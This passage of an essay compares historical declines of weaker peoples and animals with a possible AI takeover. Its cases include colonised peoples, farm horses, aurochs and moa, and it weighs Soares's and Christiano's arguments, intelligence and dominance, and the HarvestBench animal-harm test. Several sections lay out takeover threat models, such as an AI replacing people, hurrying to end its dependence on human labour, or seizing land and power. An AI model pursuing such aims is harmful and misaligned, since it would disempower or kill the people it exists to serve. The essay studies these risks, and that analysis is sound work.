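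About 85 per cent of the surviving populations have grown since, many of them by 3 or 4 per cent a year, which is among the fastest growth ever recorded for humans. A people that has lost 80 per cent of its members has to grow fivefold to recover. At 4 per cent a year this takes:

ln 5 / ln 1.04 ≈ 41 years

Some of the growth came from groups merging or from people moving in, so births alone would take longer.

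The researchers also simulated populations of different sizes for a century after contact, running each case 1,000 times. Populations of two almost always died out, while those of more than 500 almost never did. In the real censuses, the peoples that recovered had fallen to a median low of 108 people.

These figures are encouraging partly because they cover only the 238 societies that survived. About three quarters of Brazil's indigenous societies have gone extinct since the sixteenth century. Hamilton and colleagues also make their hopeful forecast conditional on the peoples keeping enough land to live on and grow.

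Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected data on 117 epidemics that had killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies. The death rate fell the longer a society had been in contact, and it also fell over the decades regardless of when contact had happened. Epidemics tend to end on their own, and survivors of some diseases are immune afterwards, but nothing similar limits a loss of land. A few hundred people could in principle rebuild humanity after an AI had done its damage, but only if the AI had stopped expanding and left them somewhere to farm.

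### When protest and law arrived in time

The colonising societies were never unanimous. Humanitarians worked in Tasmania's government and newspapers during the Black War, but they had little influence over a shepherd 50 miles from the nearest official. Between November 1830 and May 1831, Robinson freed about two dozen women from the sealers. Two of the sealers then presented themselves to the governor as decent men and persuaded him to let each sealer keep one woman.

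In California the law was on the side of the killers. The legislature that might have restrained the militias was raising money for them.

Brazil had both a success and a failure in protecting indigenous peoples in 1998. It recognised the Massaco territory for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen and whom officials knew only from traces in the forest. That same year, the government's indigenous agency moved the last six Juma more than 500 kilometres away instead of protecting their land, as it could have. The Juma had already suffered a massacre in 1964 that killed at least 60 of them, and two of the six died after the move. The others went home in 2013. One of them, Mandeí Juma, now works for the same agency, monitoring the land of uncontacted people to prevent them from being massacred.

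Protection seems to work best when it comes before the land has been taken and when someone is there to enforce it, but both are hard to arrange. According to Survival International, 36 of the 124 uncontacted groups it has identified in Brazil live on land with no protected status. Worldwide it counts at least 196 groups in ten countries. The estimate in 2000 was 70, and the increase comes from better evidence.

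Its report attributes most of the danger to people who want something from the forest. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining more than 40 per cent and agribusiness more than 20 per cent. Missionaries, who want contact with the people themselves, target more than one group in six. The report's headline claim is that almost half the groups could be wiped out within ten years (Associated Press, *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, 2025). This is a campaigner's forecast that assumes current threats continue, and its ten-year timescale is less certain than the count of groups.

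The loggers are mostly indifferent to the uncontacted groups, in the sense that worries writers on AI. The groups can't lobby anyone themselves, so their neighbours, some officials and some foreigners lobby for them, as people did for the wood ants of Berlin.

### Why, how fast, and who survived

Settlers in Tasmania and California wanted land, and many cared little about what happened to the people on it. Their motives were at first closer to the indifference model than those of the conquerors of Mexico and Peru. But within a few years of serious resistance, colonists were killing out of fear and revenge, and in California the state was paying for it. In the Andaman Islands, by contrast, the British did much of the harm while trying to make the islanders friendly.

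The declines were fast, and some Amazonian peoples lost members faster still. The last three rows use losses listed in *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*:

| Population | Decline | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 92 to 97% | 1803 to 1831 | 5 to 8 years |
| Native Californians | 80% | 1846 to 1870 | 10.3 years |
| Great Andamanese | Over 99% | 1858 to 1961 | 13 to 14 years |
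| Munduruku | 93% | 1875 to 1956 | 21 years |
| Nambikwara | 90% | 1948 to 1956 | 2.4 years |
| Xokleng of Santa Catarina | 74 to 82% | 1941 to 1943 | About 1 year |

Most of these peoples had years to see what was happening. In Tasmania, though, the best time to resist came before the danger was obvious. Aboriginal people probably still outnumbered the colonists in 1813, when most colonists lived near two river mouths and there was little to fight over. By the time sheep had filled the hunting grounds, the colonists were the majority, and at the height of the war they outnumbered Aboriginal people by about 100 to one. An AI that could copy itself might overcome a similar disadvantage in numbers in far less than 20 years.

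Survival was worse in the settler cases than in Mexico and Peru. Every people in the table has living descendants, but most of Brazil's societies are gone, and the Great Andamanese fell to 19 people. Those who survived usually had land that nobody wanted yet, had a defender among the newcomers, or, like the women on the sealers' islands, were of some value to the men who had taken them.

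## Horses and cattle: animals kept because they are useful

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Cellarius was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He argued that people were creating their own successors, because they kept giving machines more power and ability to regulate themselves. He thought people would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

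Butler expected the machines to look after people as farmers look after their stock, because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He saw that this depended on machines being unable to reproduce without help. Machines were already helping to make other machines, but he thought they were a long way from reproducing on their own. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) returns to the idea and warns that many people seem ready to accept such a future because they would be comfortable in it.

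Humans needed horses and then stopped needing them, so we can compare how humans treated them before and after. Mexico and Tasmania don't allow this comparison, because the Spaniards in Mexico always needed workers and the landowners of Tasmania never had much need for the people whose land they took. The statistics on horses are also much better than those for any conquest.

### Horses in the age of steam

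Horses remained useful after the arrival of steam engines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay, quotes a coach owner who foresaw the "annihilation" of his trade in 1831. He was right about coaches that competed with trains. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830, but only one by 1833. But railways also created work for horses, carrying goods and passengers to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

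American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, according to the census tables in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*. During those 80 years of new machinery, a prediction that the horse would disappear would have looked wrong.

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the later fall in horse numbers to warn about the future of human workers. His warning hasn't come true so far. American unemployment has generally stayed well below its 1982 peak, and median real wages haven't fallen. Workers' experience has been more like that of horses in the age of steam, when machines took over some tasks and created others, but the petrol engine eventually did nearly everything a horse could do.

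### From 26 million to 3 million

Sources differ slightly on the peak. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put it at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, which makes the halving time:

T = 45 × ln 2 / ln(26.5/3.1) ≈ 14.5 years

The halving time shortens to about 13.5 years if measured from the 1918 peak. These figures cover only farm animals. Horses in cities and elsewhere off the farm declined much faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, a halving time of under five years.

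The average also hides how much the decline on farms sped up. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives the percentages below, from which the halving times follow:

| Period | Decline | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1940 | 44% | 24 years |
| 1940 to 1950 | 46% | 11 years |
| 1950 to 1958 | 57% | Under 7 years |

Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A model that could went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. Because of these improvements, the first 20 years of the decline were a poor basis for predicting the next 20.

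### Fewer foals, then more slaughter

The decline began with breeding. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one from birth, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When the ratio is below one, it's cheaper to buy a horse than to raise one. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent.

Breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs had typically fallen by the mid-1920s to less than a third of its level ten years earlier. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep the population steady. Yet in 1930 only 13.5 per cent of farms had a tractor, and animals still supplied 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than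 12 in 1935.

Slaughter became important later. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700 horses and mules for animal food in 1940, or 6 per cent of those "disappearing" from farms. By 1956 the share was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. These percentages are rough. Csorba counts disappearances as the fall in the population from one year to the next, which leaves out animals that died and were replaced by foals. The slaughter figures leave out any plants without federal inspection. From 1940 to 1958 the inspected plants killed about 3.4 million animals, while the population fell by 11.4 million.

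Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode think people's attachment to their horses must have slowed the switch to tractors. So a species can lose nearly nine tenths of its population in 45 years even though many owners are fond of their animals and let the old ones live out their lives.

Breeding has no direct counterpart for people, who decide for themselves whether to have children. If AI stopped needing human workers, this would first affect their income.

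### Why horses could not work for less

Some economists think human workers will always have useful tasks because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an invented farm to show why this principle didn't keep horses in work. A horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage in a day (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, it frees a fifth of the tractor's day, which is enough for another 10 ton-miles. The horse is therefore useful, but it's worth keeping only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse's upkeep costs for the day.

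Yudkowsky made the same point in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argues that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue, but a horse's work may be worth less than its hay.

Hay became cheaper as tractors spread, and its price halved between 1910 and 1930. But keeping horses also took labour and land. American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. A horse needed about three acres of cropland. In 1915 the country used 93 million acres to feed its horses and mules, and by 1960 it used only 5 million. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

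Unlike horses, people can work for one another. A horse that no owner needs can't earn its feed by ploughing for other horses. If AIs took every job in their own economy but left people enough land, energy and tools, people could still farm, build and trade among themselves. Losing their usefulness would be fatal to people only if they also lost what they live on, as the horses lost their three acres.

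### Horses kept for pleasure

American horse numbers have risen since the 1950s because people enjoy riding and owning horses, but estimates of the recovery differ. A USDA survey found 5.3 million horses and related animals at the start of 1999, while the American Horse Council, a lobbying group that benefits from a high figure, estimated 9.2 million horses for 2003. Kilby thinks the higher figure, about a third of the old peak, is more complete. According to a breakdown published by US Equestrian, 81 per cent of the 9.2 million horses are used for recreation, showing or racing.

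Hardly anyone uses the wild horses on federal land in the western states, so they are a harder test of whether affection protects animals. Until the 1960s people could take them to tame, sell them for pet food, or kill them to save grass for livestock. A 1971 law protects them, but the government limits their number by removing some and giving others birth control. In the 2005 budget year it spent $39.6 million on the programme, about half of it on keeping removed animals in holding facilities, at roughly $750 a head.

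The government used to keep unadopted animals for the rest of their lives. In December 2004 Congress allowed their unrestricted sale to avoid this expense. People liked the horses enough to protect them for 30 years, but the protection weakened once it cost more than legislators wanted to pay.

### Cattle, chickens and the aurochs

Cattle and chickens are still useful, and the world has about 1.5 billion cattle and more than 20 billion chickens. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, though numbers may not be a good measure of success.

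Farmers decide where these animals live, what they eat and whether they breed. They usually send meat chickens to slaughter at about six weeks old, though a chicken can live for years. Most beef cattle die before they are three, though they could live to 15 or more. A species can be useful even when many of its members are not. Many hatcheries, for example, kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds within a day of hatching, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

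In 1863 Butler, then a sheep farmer, thought that eating meat had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away. That view is hard to apply to a chicken that spends six weeks in a crowded shed.

The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. Hunters killed it, and farmers took its grazing land, partly for domestic cattle. The last herd lived in the Jaktorów forest in Poland, where royal gamekeepers protected it. An inspection in 1564 found 38 animals, and the last one, a cow, died in 1627. Domestic cattle multiplied while the aurochs died out. Wild ancestors don't always disappear after domestication. The red junglefowl, the main wild ancestor of the chicken, still lives in Asian forests. If an AI kept people for some purpose, the human population could similarly be large even if no independent human community was left.

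### Soares on cows, horses and better trading partners

People who doubt that an AI would kill everyone sometimes point out that humans don't kill all the cows. Nate Soares answers them in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), where he also gives separate reasons to do with energy and rival AIs. His answer has four steps:

1. Being useful doesn't protect animals for ever, since the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car.
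2. Humans keep cows largely because they don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows might collapse too.
3. A capable enough AI could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment. It would therefore replace people rather than trade with them.
4. The horses that remain are there because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would keep them too, but nobody yet knows how to make one that does.

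The farm statistics support the first step. The second step is mostly right, though people have other reasons for keeping cattle, and many Hindus protect cows that no longer give milk. Humans already kill cows and use their bodies, but the herds survive because the only practical source of a new cow is another cow. Butler thought the same kind of dependence would protect people.

Soares's third step assumes more than it needs to. Tractors replaced horses because the horses' work no longer paid for their keep, not because anyone needed their bodies as material. An AI could likewise stop needing people long before it was able to rearrange their atoms. However, replacement isn't the same as killing. A farmer who bought a tractor had a reason to stop breeding horses, but he could still keep his old horse until it died of age. The conclusion that the AI would kill people requires the further assumption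 that it wants their bodies or their land, or fears what they might do.

For the fourth step, Soares requires the AI to enjoy having people around more than anything it could build from them. Horse owners don't seem to apply such a strict test. They like horses in particular, even though better vehicles exist. A reader of the 2025 essay on horses joked that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. The Amish could replace their horses, but they keep them as part of their way of life.

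In a reply to Soares, the researcher Paul Christiano put numbers on the idea that even slight concern would save people. He guessed that killing them would increase a powerful AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argued that most human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on many goals, such as avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about. American spending on wild horses fits his argument. In 2005 the government spent $39.6 million on them, which was about 16 millionths of its budget, or 16,000 times the larger of Christiano's two fractions.

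Soares answered that his essay was about an utterly indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but he wouldn't count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an improved copy. Cattle illustrate his worry well. Breeders made them smaller and more docile than the aurochs, and nobody who wanted to save the aurochs would have accepted a dairy cow instead.

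Christiano's argument seems stronger against the claim that everyone would die than against the claim that people would lose their freedom. He put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might fight one another or harm people while taking power.

### How long would people stay useful?

Soares's argument is strongest if people stop being useful soon after an AI becomes powerful. Horses stayed partly useful for decades as tractors spread. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960. In 1940, 19 per cent of farms had both tractors and animals, and only 5 per cent had tractors alone. Horses also became cheaper during the transition, which kept them competitive for longer.

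AI could likewise depend on people for years to run mines, power stations and chip factories, even after it surpassed them at planning and research. Katja Grace allowed for something similar when she wrote about trading with ants. While it depended on people, AI would have a strong practical reason not to let everyone die. But the transition could be much shorter than it was for horses, and we can't infer its length from the history of the tractor. Farmers had to wait for human engineers to invent each improvement. A capable AI could work on its own replacements for human labour, and it would have a reason to hurry if it saw its dependence on people as a weakness. Physical limits would still slow it down, because factories and power lines take time to build.

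The last tasks that people are useful for might also support very few of them. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. That work justified keeping some of the remaining animals, but not the 26 million that farms had once needed.

### What livestock show about motive, speed and survival

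Humans have kept horses and cattle mainly to exploit them. When horses stopped being useful, some owners sold them for meat, others kept them out of affection, and many stopped breeding them. Hardly any of this involved hostility. People exploited horses while they needed them, so the indifference model fits well only after that need ended.

The number of American farm horses fell at about the same average rate as the Great Andamanese population, but for a very different reason. The speed of the horses' decline depended on how soon tractors improved and how long horses live. An AI could harm people faster than this if it cut off their food or took their land, and more slowly if it only stopped employing them.

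Horses, cattle and chickens have survived as species, though the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct. The survivors have no say in their own future, which makes livestock the clearest historical precedent for disempowerment without extinction. They also show the risk of accepting Butler's comfortable servitude, because the comfort lasts only as long as the master needs or likes the servant.

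## Motive, speed and survival compared across the cases

American farm horses and the people of central Mexico declined at similar rates, halving about every 15 and 17 years, for almost entirely different reasons. The speed of a decline is therefore a poor guide to its motive, and each needs its own column:

| Case | Motive | Halving time or duration | Who survived | What decided survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
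| Ants on building plots | Indifference | About 5 days or less | Ants next door, and a few species around the new houses | Land that nobody had cleared |
| Great apes | Use of their bodies, conflict over crops, indifference | 10 years (western chimpanzees) to under 46 (Bornean orangutans) | All seven species, in much smaller numbers | Remote forest, guards and vets |
| Neanderthals | Unknown | Roughly 500 to 2,300 years | Nobody, though some of their DNA remains | Absorption, to a small extent |
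| Mexico and Peru | Exploitation, with accidental epidemics | 17 to 23 years | About a tenth; millions of descendants | Large numbers at the start, some value as workers |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Land, then conflict | 5 to 8 years | A few hundred in 1831; descendants today | Living outside the government's mission |
| Native Californians | Land, then killing paid for by the state | 10.3 years | 30,000 in 1870; descendants today | Unclear |
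| Great Andamanese | Peace around a prison, with disease | 13 to 14 years | 19 people in 1961 | Unclear |
| Sentinelese | Outsiders mostly left them alone | No known decline | Apparently the whole people | An island of little use to others, later the law |
| American farm horses and mules | Use, then neglect | 14.5 years | About 3 million in 1960 | Owners' affection, some remaining work |
| Aurochs | Hunting, demand for pasture | The last 38 died out in 63 years | None, except as domestic cattle | Usefulness, for the domestic form only |

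As far as anyone knows, only the ants declined through indifference alone. The other large losses came from a mixture of use, conflict, disease and neglect, which varied from person to person. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) notes that people treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry. In a world with many AI systems, attitudes to people might vary too.

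This makes it hard to tell what indifference would do by itself. In the first of the Tasmanian population models, disease alone would have left 43 per cent of people alive, and the loss of land and the war over it reduced this to 8 per cent. Without disease, land loss and war would then have left about one person in five (8 ÷ 43). Colonists had taken the land that many Tasmanians hunted on. On Borneo, forest clearance caused only a small part of the orangutans' decline, and most orangutans lived where the trees were still standing.

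Where historians can establish the order of events, the weaker party usually lost control before most of the deaths. Central Mexico is the clearest example, and most of the Great Andamanese decline also came after the British had settled among them. Peru is an exception, because smallpox arrived before Pizarro. Tasmania may be another, since sealers' diseases were probably reducing births before the first colonists landed. An AI wouldn't bring germs by accident, so people facing one would be more likely to lose control first, as in Mexico. Changes in who controls land, power supplies and weapons would therefore be a better warning sign than the number of deaths.

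Living on land that the stronger party doesn't want has the best record of keeping the weaker party alive, because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It stops working when someone finds a use for the land, as may happen to the Shompen of Great Nicobar. Deliberate protection has a mixed record. Mountain gorillas multiplied under the care of vets, but most of the Tasmanians whom the government took to Flinders Island died there. Usefulness kept horses alive until tractors improved, but it did much less for Mexican workers whose masters could wear them out and replace them. Absorption into modern human populations preserved a little of the Neanderthals' DNA, but their communities disappeared.

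Many of the halving times lie between 5 and 25 years, partly because researchers tend to measure from the start of a collapse to near its lowest point. The rest of the explanation is how fast ships, sheep and tractors spread, and an AI need not spread at that pace.

### Moa, rats and crows

The usual comparisons omit the moa, the large flightless birds of New Zealand, although they fit Yudkowsky's line about atoms better than apes do. Polynesian settlers hunted them for food. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the birds were gone within 120 years, when the human population was still no more than 2,000, according to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*. Voice of America's report on the same research puts the limit at 2,500 people and adds that moa had vanished from much of the island only 70 to 80 years after hunting began. New Zealand covers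 about 268,000 square kilometres, so there was at most about one person per 100 square kilometres.

The whole process may have taken a little longer. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating, puts the first settlement in the mid to late thirteenth century. By its account moa had died out in the North Island by the mid-fifteenth century and in the South Island soon afterwards.

Moa lived long, had few young and had never met a predator like humans. People also changed the landscape and brought other predators with them, as a researcher explains in Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction*. The moa could die out without anyone wanting them gone. A hunter who spared a breeding bird would probably have left it for someone else to kill.

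People killed moa for food, whereas the ants in Hawking's dam example die because they are in the way. A very small human population hunted the moa to extinction. This suggests that an AI might not have to be everywhere to do great harm, though moa couldn't warn one another or organise a defence.

Other island birds died out after them. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* uses New Zealand's record to model extinctions on other islands. It assumes that half of the doomed species disappear in the first 100 years after people arrive, and half of the remainder in the next 100. The most vulnerable go first, so the losses slow down. This halving time applies to the number of species, so it isn't comparable with the halving times in the table.

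Rats and crows, by contrast, live comfortably in cities and eat what people throw away. People have tried hard to kill rats with poison, traps and terriers, but have mostly failed. Rats have therefore fared far better than moa, which people killed for food rather than out of hostility.

Biology explains much of the difference. Rats are small, eat almost anything and can breed when they are a few months old. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* describes a similar pattern worldwide since the last ice age began, with large land animals dying out at high rates and small ones losing very few species. Researchers still argue about the causes, but most accept that people contributed. Humans are large, have few children and raise them slowly, like moa, but they eat a varied diet and live almost everywhere, like rats.

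Large animals in Africa evolved alongside humans and lost fewer species than those on other continents. A forum post, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, cites this as some reason to hope that people could adapt to AI in the same way. But the African animals had a very long time to adapt, and Africa may simply have lost its most vulnerable species earlier.

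### Does intelligence explain dominance?

The evidence for those earlier losses comes from East African carnivores. For *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (2020), Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues analysed 279 fossil records of 88 species from the past four million years. As hominin brains grew over that time from less than 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500, the extinction rate rose for carnivores weighing more than 21 kilograms but stayed constant for smaller ones.

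Changes in temperature and rainfall didn't fit this pattern. Shrinking forests fitted it about as well as growing brains did, because the two happened together. To separate them, the researchers studied where large carnivores live in Africa today. They calculated that the past changes in climate and forest should have barely changed the proportion of large carnivores, and concluded that hominins were responsible. Hominins may have hunted the carnivores' prey or driven the carnivores off their kills, perhaps with tools as simple as thorny branches.

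The fossils are good evidence for the second species argument's premise that humans dominate through superior minds, because they let us follow changes in brain size over time instead of just comparing one clever species with all the others. But tools and behaviour became more advanced as brains grew, so the fossils can't show how much of hominins' success came from individual intelligence and how much from what they learned from one another.

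AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense. If greater intelligence doesn't generally bring control, something more specific must explain why humans control other species. One candidate is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the skills and knowledge it inherits.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average twenty-first-century American who can order drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly from that of other people, many of them dead.

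Explorers have unintentionally tested the same idea. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped it at King William Island, where Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every man died. The men were as intelligent as the Inuit but did not know how to live there. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

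A people can also lose the practical knowledge it depends on. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The group adopted the tools at once and began to grow. A few hundred survivors of an AI catastrophe might therefore be enough to rebuild a population but lack the knowledge to support it.

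Individual cleverness can even be dangerous. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Cyanide can do long-term harm in amounts too small to taste, so a cook who reasoned that a step was pointless and skipped it could slowly poison the family.

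Culture still depends on intelligence. According to *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, copying others works only if they know enough to be worth copying. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports on a tournament between strategies for copying and improving behaviour. Attempts to improve on others often failed, and the best strategies relied on judging when to try. Few animals may be able to make that judgement, which would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare. Elephants would then not be a counterexample to the second species argument, because they, like moths, fall below the threshold for cumulative culture. But the argument would have to claim that AI gains from pooled knowledge as humans do, not merely that it is cleverer than a person.

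Grace thinks it probably would. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. She cautions that some knowledge exists only in habits and in equipment such as factories, and that people might refuse to give AI systems the jobs, property and legal rights that let a person benefit from society. Such a refusal could slow an AI down considerably, but only if people agreed on it and kept to it.

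If Grace is right, a lone AI somewhat cleverer than any human is less dangerous than it sounds. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. A large population of AI systems that shared everything they learned would be more dangerous, even if none of them was a genius.

The colonial cases, which involve no gap in innate ability, also suggest that dominance can come from advantages inherited from earlier societies. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook account, says historians have emphasised the conquistadors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within the empires. Cortés's men had inherited both gunpowder and the domesticated horse.

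*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) denies that superior intelligence determines which species destroy others. Its example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause an extinction that killed three quarters of all species. Many of those species were presumably more intelligent than plants. The essay says that one species can wipe out another in three ways, by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. It argues that none of these applied to AI, which still needed people to supply its power and chips, but grants that full automation could change this.

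The plant example weakens the second species argument, but it isn't reassuring about AI. If mindless organisms can wipe out most species by changing the air, an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to do something similar.

### Does intelligence help a species to last?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive for long, even if it helps one dominate others. Horseshoe crabs have existed without general intelligence for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, small bodies and varied diets helped animals survive, and nothing in the fossil record suggests that large brains did. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it,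 and that even a well-aligned AI with general intelligence would have the same problem.

Comparing horseshoe crabs with humans is unfair because it sets a group of species against a single one. Mammals or primates would be a fairer match for the crabs. Klotz acknowledges that the comparison is also weak because we see only the mindless lineages that lasted, not the many that died out. He also accepts that people, unlike crabs, can pass on knowledge about avoiding disasters, although they also pass on knowledge of weapons.

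Evidence from more recent extinctions suggests the opposite. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. For a given body size, the living species had brains 53 per cent larger on average after an adjustment for broad group, such as primates or carnivores, and 14 per cent larger after a fuller adjustment for how closely the species were related. Both body size and brain size were linked to extinction, but the link with body size was stronger.

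Klotz cites a study of living mammals that found the opposite: species with large brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have long pregnancies and small litters. Both findings could be right, since a large brain may help an animal cope with a new threat but also slow a species' recovery from losses. The extinctions studied by Dembitzer and colleagues are more relevant to AI than those caused by the asteroid, because many of the mammals faced clever newcomers, humans, as well as a changing climate. The brainier species survived more often.

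Even if Klotz is right, his argument doesn't answer the second species argument. An AI might dominate the Earth for a thousand years and then destroy itself, surviving for far less time than the horseshoe crab has, but it would still have plenty of time to harm people.

### Why the cases can't give a probability

Two of the ten cases in the table, the Neanderthals and the aurochs, ended in extinction. That 20 per cent share depends on which cases are included, so we can't treat it as the weaker party's chance of dying out. Adding the moa and the dodo raises the share to 4 in 12, or a third. Adding rats, crows, pigeons and cockroaches instead lowers it to 2 in 14, or a seventh. We can't tell from the cases which list is correct.

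People remember dramatic cases, and a writer who wants to warn about AI has little reason to mention species that live well alongside humans, such as pigeons. Suppose a powerful species meets 1,000 weaker ones and wipes out 20 of them. A book about five of the 20 could be entirely accurate, but a reader who took those five as typical would expect extinction every time, when the true rate was 2 per cent. A writer who wanted to reassure people could mislead them just as easily by writing only about dogs.

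People also sometimes blame the stronger party for extinctions it didn't cause. A commenter on the forum post about extinctions wrote that humans had outcompeted and wiped out every other hominin, and would probably share the fate of *Ardipithecus* or *Homo habilis*. But *Ardipithecus* died out millions of years before *Homo sapiens* existed.

Similar cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth with the formula:

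Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always turn out alike. If r were 0.5, ten cases would count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent cases. Nobody has measured r for these cases, but it can't be close to zero, because several come from European expansion in the same few centuries, and Pizarro had consulted Cortés.

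Above all, *Homo sapiens* is the stronger party in every case. *Destructive by nature?* argues that if people caused the extinctions of large animals, they have dominated other species for at least 50,000 years, beginning long before farming. Destructiveness would then be a trait of our species rather than a product of modern life. More examples of harm by humans would therefore tell us little about how other powerful agents behave.

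Writing about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo warned that one set of case studies "doesn't prove anything about AI". A proper rate would need a rule for choosing cases, set before anyone looked at the results, such as including every bird species on every island that people reached. Biologists could calculate that rate for birds meeting humans, but applying it to people meeting AI would require some reason to think that AI would behave as humans have. Estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover, such as Christiano's, rest on reasoning about AI and not on a count of past victims.

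## How AI differs from every human precedent

People build AI systems and choose much of what those systems learn from. Aboriginal Tasmanians had no such influence over how British landowners were raised, and gorillas had none over what humans came to want. AI also differs from every conqueror and coloniser in how fast it improves, what it needs, and how little it might lose by leaving people alone. Some of these differences make people safer than the ants or the apes were, and others put them in more danger.

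### Built by people and trained on their writing

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing, then train them further to behave as the developers want. Anthropic has published a description of the character it hopes its model, Claude, will have. The description lists 14 values for Claude to weigh against one another, including the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings. Anthropic also suggests that Claude "may be humanlike in many ways", because it emerged mainly from human experience.

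An AI could learn concern for weaker beings from the writing of the people it might one day overpower, a reason for hope that has no counterpart in the historical cases. But human writing also includes veal recipes and defences of colonialism, so we have to look at what models learn from it. Since researchers can't yet observe how an AI treats people who are powerless against it, they can study how it treats animals instead.

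*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a farming game. Each model drove two tractors to harvest corn while 18 animals wandered about the pasture. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel. The tank held about 200 units, more than enough to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Driving over a rock used 10 units, and all nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

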